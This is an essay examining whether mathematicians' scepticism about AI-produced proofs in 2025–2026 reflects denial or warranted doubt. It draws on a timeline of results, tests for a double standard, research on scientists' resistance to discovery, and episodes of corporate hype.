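# Whether mathematicians downplay AI out of denial, and how beliefs about a model's strength shape the judging of its proofs

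## What AI has done in mathematics, and what "denial" would mean

Between July 2025 and December 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems went from solving competition problems for school students to proving the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that are trained on enormous amounts of text and write answers to written requests, called prompts. At each step, some experts said that the newest result showed less than it seemed to. They may have been in denial about a rival to their own skills, they may have had good grounds for doubt at the time, or they may have been arguing about a different question, what mathematics is for. Telling these explanations apart requires some vocabulary, a timeline of events, and a definition of denial specific enough to test whether it applies to a given person.

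### Conjectures, proofs and checks

A conjecture is a general statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. A proof is a chain of logical steps that leads to the statement from agreed assumptions and earlier theorems. Examples alone, however many, never amount to a proof. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number (a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself) for every whole number n from 0 to 39. But at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and this single counterexample refutes the claim that the formula always gives primes.

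An open problem is a question nobody has settled. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was open for 167 years. It puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a standard estimate. The mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He (2026) recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that Riemann's evidence was a handful of cases worked out by hand.

Mathematicians have traditionally checked one another's proofs by refereeing. A journal sends a paper to experts in its field, usually unpaid, who judge whether it is correct and deserves publication. Referees miss errors, and Yang-Hui He calls it an uncomfortable fact that some papers in the best journals are wrong.

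A formal proof is written in a programming language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Lean checks each proof with a small trusted program called the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), written by one of Lean's developers, describes this kernel. Most formal proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have built over years. If the kernel accepts a proof, people mainly still need to check that the theorem in the code is the one they intended. A proof can pass the kernel's check even if it is unreadable and nobody understands it.

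### From the Olympiad to the four-dimensional sphere

- July 2025: Several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported a gold-medal score of 35 points out of 42 in OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*.
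- February 2026: A group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge made up of ten research questions unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data. Within a week, and with varying amounts of human help, AI models had solved more than half.
- May 2026: OpenAI announced an AI-generated disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 and which concerns how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane.
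- June 2026: In First Proof's second batch, expert referees passed at least one AI answer to seven of the ten problems.
- July 2026: Claude Fable, a model from the company Anthropic, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about equations with polynomial terms. It fitted in a tweet, as Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, reports, and it arrived days before the field's four-yearly congress.
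- 1 August 2026: OpenAI published ten results, each of which settled or substantially advanced a long-standing open problem, with a formal proof for each.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Who deserves the credit is in dispute.
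- 6 October 2026: OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems.
- 20 November 2026: Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, a number theorist, published 17 million lines of Lean code, produced with Claude, that prove the Riemann hypothesis. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no outside force, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts.
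- 4 December 2026: OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

Yang-Hui He finished his essay before the last two entries on the list, and he already thought 2026 was perhaps the most dramatic year in mathematics since Euclid. The essay also cites an adage, usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever has not been done yet. Anyone who holds to that definition can deny that any entry on the list is an achievement of AI.

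### What a capability claim leaves blank

The claim that "AI can do mathematics" is too vague to be true or false. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the Fields Medalist Terence Tao rewrites it as a template: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, at some success rate and some level of correctness and quality. Each "some" is a blank, and each way of filling the blanks gives a different claim. These claims range from a machine occasionally doing something useful at great expense to a machine doing most of what mathematicians do, cheaply and without human supervision.

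Two of OpenAI's releases show how much the details behind AI results in mathematics vary, even within one company. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives the details for the August results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed at the time that the company had not said how many attempts failed. For the October results, TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the number of problems tried, Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) describes the prompting, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives the computing time.

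| Blank | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Internal version of a coming model | Unreleased internal model |
| Tasks and fields | Ten open problems, from sphere packing to cryptography | About 4,000 problems across mathematics |
| Expense | About $2,000 in all for finding the solutions | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for most results |
| Supervision | Model found the arguments; people prepared the papers with its help | One prompt to one agent for most results |
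| Success rate | No count of failures | 372 groups of results, or about one for every eleven problems |
| Correctness and quality | Formal proof for every result | From Fields Medal level to wrong, in Yang-Hui He's account |

The August release provides strong evidence of correctness but none of success rate, and the October evidence is nearly the reverse. Tao complains that most public evidence has gaps like these. Companies announce successes but not failures (reporting bias), and they often leave out the number of attempts, the human scaffolding, the computing used and how far the problem overlapped with published work. One correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis establishes that some system, with some help, can solve a major problem, however many failures went unreported. But a claim about how often a system succeeds is worth very little unless the failures are reported too.

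Two people can fill in the blanks differently and think they disagree. One mathematician might say that AI solves nine research problems in ten, and a colleague might reply that it solves one in ten. Both could be quoting FrontierMath, a set of tests run by the research organisation Epoch AI, on which Yang-Hui He worked. Its Tier 4 contains problems that a professional might hand to an advanced postdoctoral researcher. Each has a single exact number as its answer, which its author knows. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable was getting about 90% of them right. Epoch also keeps a collection of 49 problems that were unsolved when the collection began. By autumn, AI alone had solved five of them, and people working with AI had solved another five. The first speaker has filled in "tasks" with problems that have a known, checkable answer, while the second has filled it in with open problems and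 set "supervision" to none. They have not yet disagreed about any fact, and neither is naive or in denial.

### Four questions about any result

Even when all the details of an AI result are known, people who argue over it may be answering different questions: whether it is correct, whether the machine did it alone, whether it matters, and what to expect from the next result. The answers depend on different evidence, so a person can reasonably say yes to one question and no to another.

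Correctness is the easiest to settle, and the record is strong but uneven. The day after Alpöge's release, the maintainers of Lean and its library certified the Riemann proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Many of the October papers came without any formal proof. Another release was only partly checked. Lean accepted its central theorem on the four-dimensional sphere, but the check did not cover the further claim that infinitely many such exotic spheres exist, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). OpenAI had reached the main result by two routes. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that one of them used tools Morrison had helped to invent, but noted that this route had no Lean proof, "so maybe it is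 nonsense!" Morrison was joking, but experts do now expect a formal proof and notice when it is missing.

The results in the chronology differ in how much the AI did alone. Most of the October results followed from a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes in a digest of the coverage that the Riemann proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, did a larger share of the work himself when he used ChatGPT in October 2025 to settle a question about optimisation that dated from 1983. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs with useful pieces in them. Ryu kept the pieces, threw out the errors and asked again, for about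 twelve hours over three days, to get a simplified case. Describing all of these results as "AI proves theorem" hides most of what a working mathematician would want to know. But heavy guidance does not make the AI's share small, since experts had guided each other on the Riemann hypothesis for a century and a half without proving it.

Mathematicians usually judge a result's importance by what others do with it, and some AI results can already be judged this way. Within about three months of the unit distance disproof, OpenAI could list five papers by other researchers that built on it, on subjects as different as sums and products of real numbers and the difficulty of finding the two most distant points in a set. But Tao lists many goals for mathematics besides solving problems, including new theories, the training of students and understanding, and a result can serve one goal while doing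 little for the others. A proof that nobody can yet explain, for example, solves a problem but adds little understanding.

Most of the difficulty lies in judging what a result implies about future AI systems, because those systems do not exist yet. After the Olympiad, a cautious reader could point out that its problems are puzzles with known answers, so a gold medal did not show that a machine could do research. That was correct, but it was a poor guide to the following twelve months. The opposite mistake is to assume that one verified proof is enough to show how soon the next will come.

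### How to tell whether someone is in denial

Denial means rejecting a capability claim because it is unwelcome, despite evidence that the same person would accept in a comparable case. That motive is hard to establish, since nobody can observe a colleague's thoughts and most mathematicians have some reason to find these results unwelcome. In Philadelphia in July, Howlett met a community full of anxiety about its future, but anxious people can still judge evidence well. Three tests therefore look at how a person treats the evidence, which can be observed.

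The first test is whether the person holds human work to the same standard. On 20 November, the day Alpöge released the Claude proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by a human mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, that aimed at a general form of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft, which Masullo also regards as far from ready. A mathematician who doubted both on Friday and accepted the machine-checked Claude proof on Saturday was applying the same standard to both. It would be a double standard to trust a Lean proof from a colleague but refuse the same kind of proof from Claude.

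Extra scrutiny of AI work is not in itself a double standard. Johannes Schmitt of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich told Quanta Magazine that the models' mistakes are strange because hardly any trained person would make so many basic errors and also come up with subtle, original, correct ideas. A referee who reads the routine steps of a good human paper quickly is relying on a link between skill and care that does not hold for these systems, so it is reasonable to read their prose proofs more slowly. That caution is no longer reasonable once a proof assistant's kernel has accepted the proof and the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because the author's habits then have no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

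A second test is whether the person said beforehand what would change their mind. In late 2023 Yang-Hui He and others proposed a standard they called the Birch Test, after the number theorist Bryan Birch. A machine passes if it produces, without human steering, a conjecture that people can state clearly and that is hard and interesting enough for specialists to work on. By autumn 2026, in Yang-Hui He's judgement, no major AI conjecture had passed. A sceptic who cites the Birch Test today is using a standard that was set in advance. By contrast, someone who called the Olympiad the real test in 2024, then research in 2025, and now the invention of whole new theories has changed their standard twice.

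That second person has moved the goalposts, which means replacing a test of ability with a harder one after a machine passes the first. Epoch AI had to do the same with FrontierMath, because a test that everyone passes can't show differences in ability. It launched the benchmark after AI reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, added a harder tier as scores rose, and later moved on to open problems. Moving the goalposts is a problem when the person who sets the new test won't acknowledge that a machine passed the old one.

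The third test is therefore whether the person revised their view when the evidence changed. Yang-Hui He says that at their regular lunches Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, for years answered his enthusiasm about AI with calm counterexamples. Shortly after the October release, Wiles said, "I think I have chosen a good time to retire." Whatever else he meant, he had revised his view. Mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone also revised theirs when they began to experiment with them after the Olympiad. A revision can be partial, so someone who used to say that AI could not do research, and now says that it cannot build theories, has revised their view if they admit that the first claim turned out to be false.

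Failing some of these tests is stronger evidence of denial than failing others. Failing only the second proves little, because hardly anyone writes down in advance what would change their mind. A double standard combined with a refusal to revise is much harder to explain innocently. The tests also apply to enthusiasts, some of whom have money or reputation riding on strong claims about AI's capabilities. They could just as fairly be asked what would lower their confidence.

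Several attitudes can be mistaken for denial. One is honest error. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still put the event at 2035. They were wrong by about nine years, but a bad forecast becomes denial only if the forecaster then explains the event away. Another is warranted doubt, which differs from error because the doubter may never have been wrong. A specialist who declined on 7 October to believe a particular one of the 722 papers until somebody had checked it was behaving sensibly, since some of them were mistaken. Such doubt is warranted only until the result of the check is known.

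An objection of value does not lapse in that way, because it was never about what the machine can do. In August, students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon", in which a hundred teams would use AI to attack open problems for 40 hours, with $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic. A graduate student drafted an open letter against it. The signatories feared that companies would take credit for students' work and that the event would bring a flood of poor papers and harm the mathematical community. About 2,000 mathematicians signed, and about 2,000 people applied to take part or to judge, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports. No new theorem from a machine could have answered the letter. The organisers resolved the dispute by agreeing that teams would look for new proofs of old results. Tao observes that people sometimes conflate the truth of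 a capability claim with its desirability. A critic who wishes that AI could not do something can come to claim that it cannot, and a reader can mistake a critic's view that AI should not do something for a claim that it cannot. An objection of value may also hide denial, when someone who used to say that a machine could never do a thing starts to say, once it has, that the thing was never worth doing.

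All of this applies to individual people, not to mathematicians as a group. In 2025 one researcher says that the Olympiad is not research. In the spring another says that First Proof's questions were small ones, and in November a third says that 17 million lines of code explain nothing. Each may have held a single view throughout and stated it once, even though the statements, read in sequence, look like a profession giving up one position after another without admitting it. To show that anyone moved the goalposts, one has to compare what the same person said before and after.

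## The case that mathematicians are in denial

The most prominent person to accuse mathematicians of denial is the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. He won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, on 23 July 2026, and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He had already made the accusation in an interview for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. O'Toole (2026), in *Candidate for melancholy quotation of the year*, posted part of it to the American Dialect Society's mailing list the day before the award. Tsimerman saw a lot of "cope" (internet slang for a comforting story that shields someone from a painful fact) among his colleagues. He thought most of them either concluded that language models would never be as good as mathematicians because they weren't yet, or assumed that AI would prove the simple lemmas, the small auxiliary results inside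 a longer proof, and leave the major theorems to people. He believed that both views were wrong and that mathematics would stop being a profession.

Tsimerman also expected, in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, by July 2028. He had been more careful in the *Notices*, where he estimated perhaps two years for AI to prove statements it is given and perhaps five for everything else, including choosing problems and judging their beauty, with wide uncertainty. He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries about preparing them for careers that may not exist. AI has progressed at proving at least as fast as he expected. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thought after only four months that people would look back on that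 proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them. The rest of Tsimerman's forecast is still unresolved.

Tsimerman argues that his colleagues keep moving the goalposts for AI in a predictable direction. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that several mathematicians at the July congress in Philadelphia said AI would not be good at theory-building, the invention of new definitions and frameworks. Tsimerman replied that people had first said a machine that could speak would never do mathematics, then that one that could solve contest problems would never do research. "I mostly want people to grapple with that reality," he said of the machines he expects.

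Greg Burnham, who works on benchmarks at Epoch AI, described a milder failing. He said mathematicians tend to comment on what the models can do now without trying to understand where they are heading, and that many other people are tempted to do the same. Such comments can quickly go out of date. In August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that the six remaining Millennium Prize problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people. That was a fair description of the models then available, but OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution a few weeks later. Still, Burnham thought the evidence so far was consistent both with AI hitting a ceiling on new ideas and with AI going on to produce them.

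The programmer Fernando Borretti went further in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* on 2 August, the day after OpenAI published its ten results. He listed the ways people would console themselves and answered each one. He argued that the machines will have better taste than the people who hope to direct them, that they will teach their discoveries better than people can, and that the new mathematics will eventually be too far from elementary mathematics for anyone to reach in a lifetime. The consolation he found interesting is that people still play chess, although computers are far better at it. He replied that hardly anyone needs a stronger chess engine, whereas science and engineering depend on mathematics, so firms that wait for a human to understand each result will lose to firms that don't.

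The items on this list are hopes about what people will do once AI can do mathematics, and hardly any is a denial that it can. In replying to them, Borretti assumes that machines will surpass people in taste, teaching and judgement. Borretti admits writing as if all this were certain, for simplicity, and raises what is probably the best counter-argument, that the training behind the recent gains works where a computer can check the answer and may not carry over to work that a computer can't check. A mathematician who believes this may be wrong, but has not rejected any evidence.

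### Shrinking a result and refusing it

The blogger Nick Drozd distinguishes between people who accept a result but downplay it and people who reject it. Rejection is easier to test, because a checked proof can show that it is wrong. Most of the resistance that mathematicians have voiced in public is downplaying.

One way to downplay a result is to call it merely a construction, meaning a particular object with the required property, such as an arrangement of points. Finding one may depend more on a long search than on insight. In July, a reader of a mathematics blog argued that AI's biggest successes had been counterexamples, sharper bounds and better algorithms. The reader thought none of these was particularly deep, and that professionals had missed them because nobody wants to spend six months on that kind of grind. Another reader replied that plenty of professionals do that and enjoy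 it.

The first comment described the headline results up to July fairly accurately. But Howlett judged that any one of that summer's big results would, a few months earlier, have been enough to get a young mathematician a prominent publication and a coveted tenure-track job. A department that would have hired a person for such a result but is unimpressed when a machine produces it has a double standard. The comment also stopped being accurate in November, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which could not have come from a single example.

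A second response is that the solution must already be in the literature, and that the model might be repeating a forgotten proof from its training text. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told *Nature* that a year earlier people had thought the models might never go beyond their training data (Castelvecchi, 2026). By the time he spoke, mathematicians had begun to see surprising connections between subfields in the models' work, for example on Erdős problem 1196. The suspicion is still fair, because in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced solutions to open Erdős problems that a model had in fact found in existing papers. Anyone can test the suspicion by looking for the earlier paper. It becomes denial when nobody finds one and the sceptic says instead that the ingredients were already known, since that is true of nearly every human proof.

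The Association for Human Mathematics, which wants research to be free of dependence on AI companies, made the charge of publicity most sharply. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complained that the companies use such milestones as "little more than publicity" for the superintelligence they wish to build. This is at least partly right about their motives, though a proof used for publicity can still be correct. Howlett found that the industry believes mastering mathematics will persuade investors it is on the path to superintelligence. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Coda Story much the same about the sales pitch. But he added that the models really do produce new mathematics, so a critic can deny the extent of their usefulness but "can't say it's all BS".

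The association also wrote in its statement that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. That doubt was reasonable on 20 November, the day of the announcement. The Lean maintainers answered it the next day by certifying the proof, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes their certification as expressing "full confidence". Refereed papers don't offer full certainty either. A member who still repeats the claim in December, while trusting colleagues' refereed papers, fails two of the three tests for denial, because they hold the machine to a stricter standard and did not revise their view after the proof was checked. The association's other complaints, about accountability, understanding and the power of a few companies, do not depend on this claim.

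In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede would withhold the word "proof" in another way, by reserving it for arguments that people can share and understand. They do not dispute that AI has been settling important conjectures, and they openly propose a new ideal of proof rather than claiming that it was always the standard. Whether the new ideal is good depends on how much understanding matters.

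Jordan Ellenberg described this reclassification long before there were any such results. In the 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, which Understanding AI quotes, Ellenberg observed that many calculations used to count as research, but "once your laptop can do it, it's not mathematics anymore". Ellenberg predicted that if machines take over much of today's research, mathematicians will reclassify that as "computation" too and stay just ahead of the machines. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman, made a similar prediction at a 2026 press conference, saying that people will invent the theories, AI will do some of the technical details, and people will redefine what the technical details are as AI gets stronger.

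Ellenberg's passage is accurate as history, since nobody today earns credit for multiplying long numbers, and it may also prove right about jobs. But it isn't evidence about what AI can do, because if mathematics is defined as whatever machines can't do, no machine achievement can count as mathematics. Tesler's adage about AI has the same problem. Ellenberg was open about this redefinition and made an exception for machines that completely surpass human mental powers. It would be unfair to call the passage denial, since it reads more like a description, twelve years early, of how mathematicians would change their standards as machines improved.

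By the summer of 2026, much of mathematicians' resistance to AI centered on theory-building. Peter Sarnak, Tsimerman's graduate adviser, told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians like to sort one another into problem solvers and theory builders (he counts Tsimerman as both). Once machines were solving problems, theory-building was the obvious thing left to claim for humans. *The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (Li and Litt, 2026), a September interview with Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, presents a careful version of this view. Litt says that some of AI's results are impressive, but that today's models still struggle with intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions. Others can check that claim against the models' work, and when Litt made it, no major AI conjecture had passed the Birch Test. Other mathematicians go further and predict that AI will never build theories.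 They need to support that forecast with a reason that would not also have ruled out AI's success at contest problems and research.

Tsimerman's pattern does not refute that forecast, though, because it consists of two earlier barriers that he could list only because they had fallen. A mathematician writing in Boston Review in June described a similar syllogism that circulates among colleagues, which starts from the premise that "they" said an AI could never solve Go. Different people may have been wrong about Go, about contests and about research. Establishing whether experts' surprises have all run one way would also require counting them.

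In December, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduced a guest post by Mark Braverman of Princeton as being about a final stronghold for human mathematicians, which is imposing their will about which mathematics is interesting. That sounds like the next retreat Tsimerman would have predicted. Yet Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, begins by granting that AI has proved results of the Riemann hypothesis's stature. He objects to treating mathematicians as spectators who can only ask what will happen to their field. Even if a machine had excellent taste in mathematics, that wouldn't settle who ought to choose.

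### What mathematicians stand to lose

People who suspect denial usually point to identity, status or livelihood. The importance of identity is clear in what mathematicians write about themselves. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) holds that nobody would stay in the profession without finding the process of doing mathematics satisfying. Some of the author's colleagues were excited about the change in that process and others were grieving, and the author felt both. Tsimerman finds satisfaction in solving hard problems and being first. He warned in May that if problem-solving disappears, many people who enjoy mathematics for that reason may no longer want to do it.

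Mathematicians' status also depends on proving theorems. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes an honour code under which a mathematician earns respect by proving theorems first, while explaining them counts as work for second-rate minds. Bessis writes that mathematicians complain about the code in private but keep to it in public. A machine that proves theorems easily therefore threatens the way the profession has ranked its members. Early-career mathematicians worry most about their livelihoods. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Understanding AI that they are generally more anxious because they are less established. Funding may also be at risk, since a White House report that argued for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions used AI in mathematics as a case study.

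If loss of status produced denial, Fields medallists ought to show it, since they have the most to lose. In September, 25 of them signed a declaration against the way AI companies were pursuing mathematics. The declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, begins by granting that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. Another medallist, Timothy Gowers, twice watched GPT 5.6 Pro solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. The Decoder reports that he found this "not particularly pleasant" but was glad the problems were solved. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accept in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, and they want the profession to give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication counts.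 None of these people denied AI's ability, though all of them had a motive to. They are a select group, however, and a medal may make it easier to be candid.

### Research on resistance in science

If mathematicians are in denial about AI, they would not be the first scholars to resist a discovery. In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber published a paper in *Science* on scientists' resistance to scientific discovery, and complained in its subtitle that this resistance had been studied less than the religious and ideological kinds. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote that the subject has a "venerable history" (Lederberg 2004, *resistance to scientific discovery*). Barber traced resistance partly to the theories and methods scientists already held, and partly to professional standing, specialisation and age. In one of his cases, the physicist Lord Rayleigh's name had come off a paper he wrote,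 and a committee rejected it because they took the writer for a crank. They found merit in the paper once they learned who had written it. Such cases show that resistance happens but not how often, and Barber himself warned that they do not prove scientists resist discoveries more than they accept them.

The physicist Max Planck had said, more harshly, that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this in the American life sciences. From 12,935 elite scientists, they identified the 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups articles by subject, ignoring who cites or works with whom, to find the small subfields in which each had recently published. They matched these with subfields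 of similar scientists who were still alive, then compared how publication changed in the two groups after the death, so that any trend common to both would cancel out.

Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield and everybody else published more, by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version of the study. The newcomers came largely from other fields and drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars while they were alive, though the stars had not generally used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out.

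That evidence about biomedicine is careful, but it transfers poorly to mathematicians and AI. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying it to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics with its very small teams. They measured who published where, not what anyone believed. They also studied ordinary progress within a settled framework. For real upheavals, they note that tests have given little support to the idea that established scientists accept new ideas more slowly than novices. OpenAI, an outsider, also did not hold back from mathematics until a leading figure died.

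Younger mathematicians may even be more resistant to AI than older ones. Michael Harris, a mathematician in Paris, told Coda Story that resistance to any use of AI in mathematics was growing, especially among young people. Refusing to use a tool is different from denying that it works, but the people Harris describes do not fit Planck's picture of stubborn older scientists.

### Motives on both sides

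Having a motive to believe something doesn't make the belief false. A mathematician who dreads unemployment can still be right that a particular proof has a hole in it. But a strong motive can make an opinion useless as evidence. If someone would call a result shallow whether it was shallow or deep, their saying so isn't evidence either way, and the listener has to examine the result.

The same reasoning applies to the companies. If a firm would announce a breakthrough whether or not it had made one, its announcement is not evidence of a breakthrough. One start-up's slogan is "Solve math, solve everything". Tsimerman's position now has a commercial side too. The journalist who interviewed him for New Scientist pointed out in Ultracold's *World’s Best Mathematicians Discuss AI with Me* that stressing AI's dangers benefits the companies that sell it, because it underscores their power, although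 she was struck by his candour and apparent altruism. But he is also predicting the end of the activity he loves most. His views could serve his interests or go against them, and neither explanation helps determine whether AI will be building theories by 2028.

Interviews record what people accept, so they are better evidence than guesses about motive. The reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students. A fair number had found AI helpful in their research, mostly in limited ways and most often for learning techniques from unfamiliar parts of the literature. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had used ChatGPT to construct a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by fixed rules) with special properties he needed, which would have been very hard to find even with a computer program. Vasiliy Neckrasov,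 a graduate student at Brandeis University, was paying $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex and used it to search papers, fill gaps in proofs and review his drafts.

People who pay for a tool and use its output in their research are not denying that it can do mathematics. The sample is imperfect. Congress-goers willing to talk to a reporter about AI may be unusually open to it, and more than 2,600 people had signed a petition to boycott the event over war, American politics and the risks to visiting academics. The interviews also took place before the August results and what followed. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that mathematicians refuse to look at what AI can do. People who underrate the models may just not have tried them. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would once have taken weeks, and he thinks most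 mathematicians don't realise this is possible. But he expects some academics to stay sceptical "until the very end", like John Henry, the folk hero who worked himself to death racing a steam drill.

The interviews support Tsimerman more on the future. Many of the interviewees who used AI seemed to expect that it would keep complementing human talent, and Avigad noticed that people feel less threatened by AI as a powerful search engine than by AI that proves results directly. That preference could easily shape their forecasts. Neckrasov wants AI to work on his ideas and help him process them faster "rather than replace my own ideas". This is a reasonable thing to want, but it is no reason to expect that AI will remain a tool.

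## The case that the doubts are earned

Some mathematicians doubt AI announcements because earlier ones were wrong. The best-known case, from October 2025, concerns problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made considerable progress on another eleven. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then made a stronger claim. He wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

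Weil's version was false. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, who heads the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, replied, "This is embarrassing." Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil's post soon disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. The Decoder adds that Sébastien Bubeck, also of OpenAI, knew what GPT-5 had contributed but still used the phrase "found solutions". The phrase can mean either solving a problem or looking up the answer, and most readers thought it meant solving.

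Bloom thought the model's skill at searching the literature was "already useful and impressive enough" without exaggeration. The suspicion continued after the episode, though. When OpenAI and the start-up Harmonic said in January 2026 that their systems had solved an Erdős problem, some mathematicians replied that the result resembled earlier human work, according to TechSpot. By September, AI systems had contributed substantially to solving dozens of Erdős problems, as Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports. People who doubted Weil in October 2025 were right, but a year later his post was outdated as evidence that the models only look things up. A company that has made a false claim deserves less trust when it next asks people to take its word, but its record has no bearing on a proof that anybody can check.

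### A failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026 Anthropic published an account of a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs that make it zero) carry detailed information about the primes. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Before August, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do.

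Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and about 60 copies of Claude spent a day and a half running numerical checks and reviewing one another's arguments. They did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they improved the known bound by proving that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line. Claude later produced a Lean proof of that bound with another employee. According to Anthropic, Sumner had contributed little beyond encouragement such as "keep going".

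The new bound was a real advance on a neighbouring problem, but it was not two-thirds of a proof. Even a bound of 100% would have allowed infinitely many exceptions, just as there are infinitely many perfect squares even though they make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that he saw no way to get from these approaches to the hypothesis itself. He also thought the neighbouring problem had needed a real new idea, which the AI seemed to have supplied. He praised the company for its restraint and for crediting earlier work.

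In August, a sceptic could say that AI had tried the Riemann hypothesis and failed, and Anthropic would have agreed. About three months later, Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had examined the August paper, released a full proof. Maynard may still have been right, since he was judging a particular method and made no forecast about the next model. But a reader who took the failure to mean that AI was far from a proof would have been badly misled. Anthropic ended its post with the thought that Claude, "like many of us, underestimates the rate of AI progress".

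### Successes without a count of attempts

Companies rarely publish their failures in such detail. Tao lists what they tend to leave out: attempts, human help, computing and overlap with published work. These omissions can make a true announcement misleading. The Erdős episode was a case of overlap, since the answers were already in print. The number of attempts is harder for outsiders to see, because they can't tell from a correct proof how many other problems the same system failed to solve. Willison noticed this gap in OpenAI's August results.

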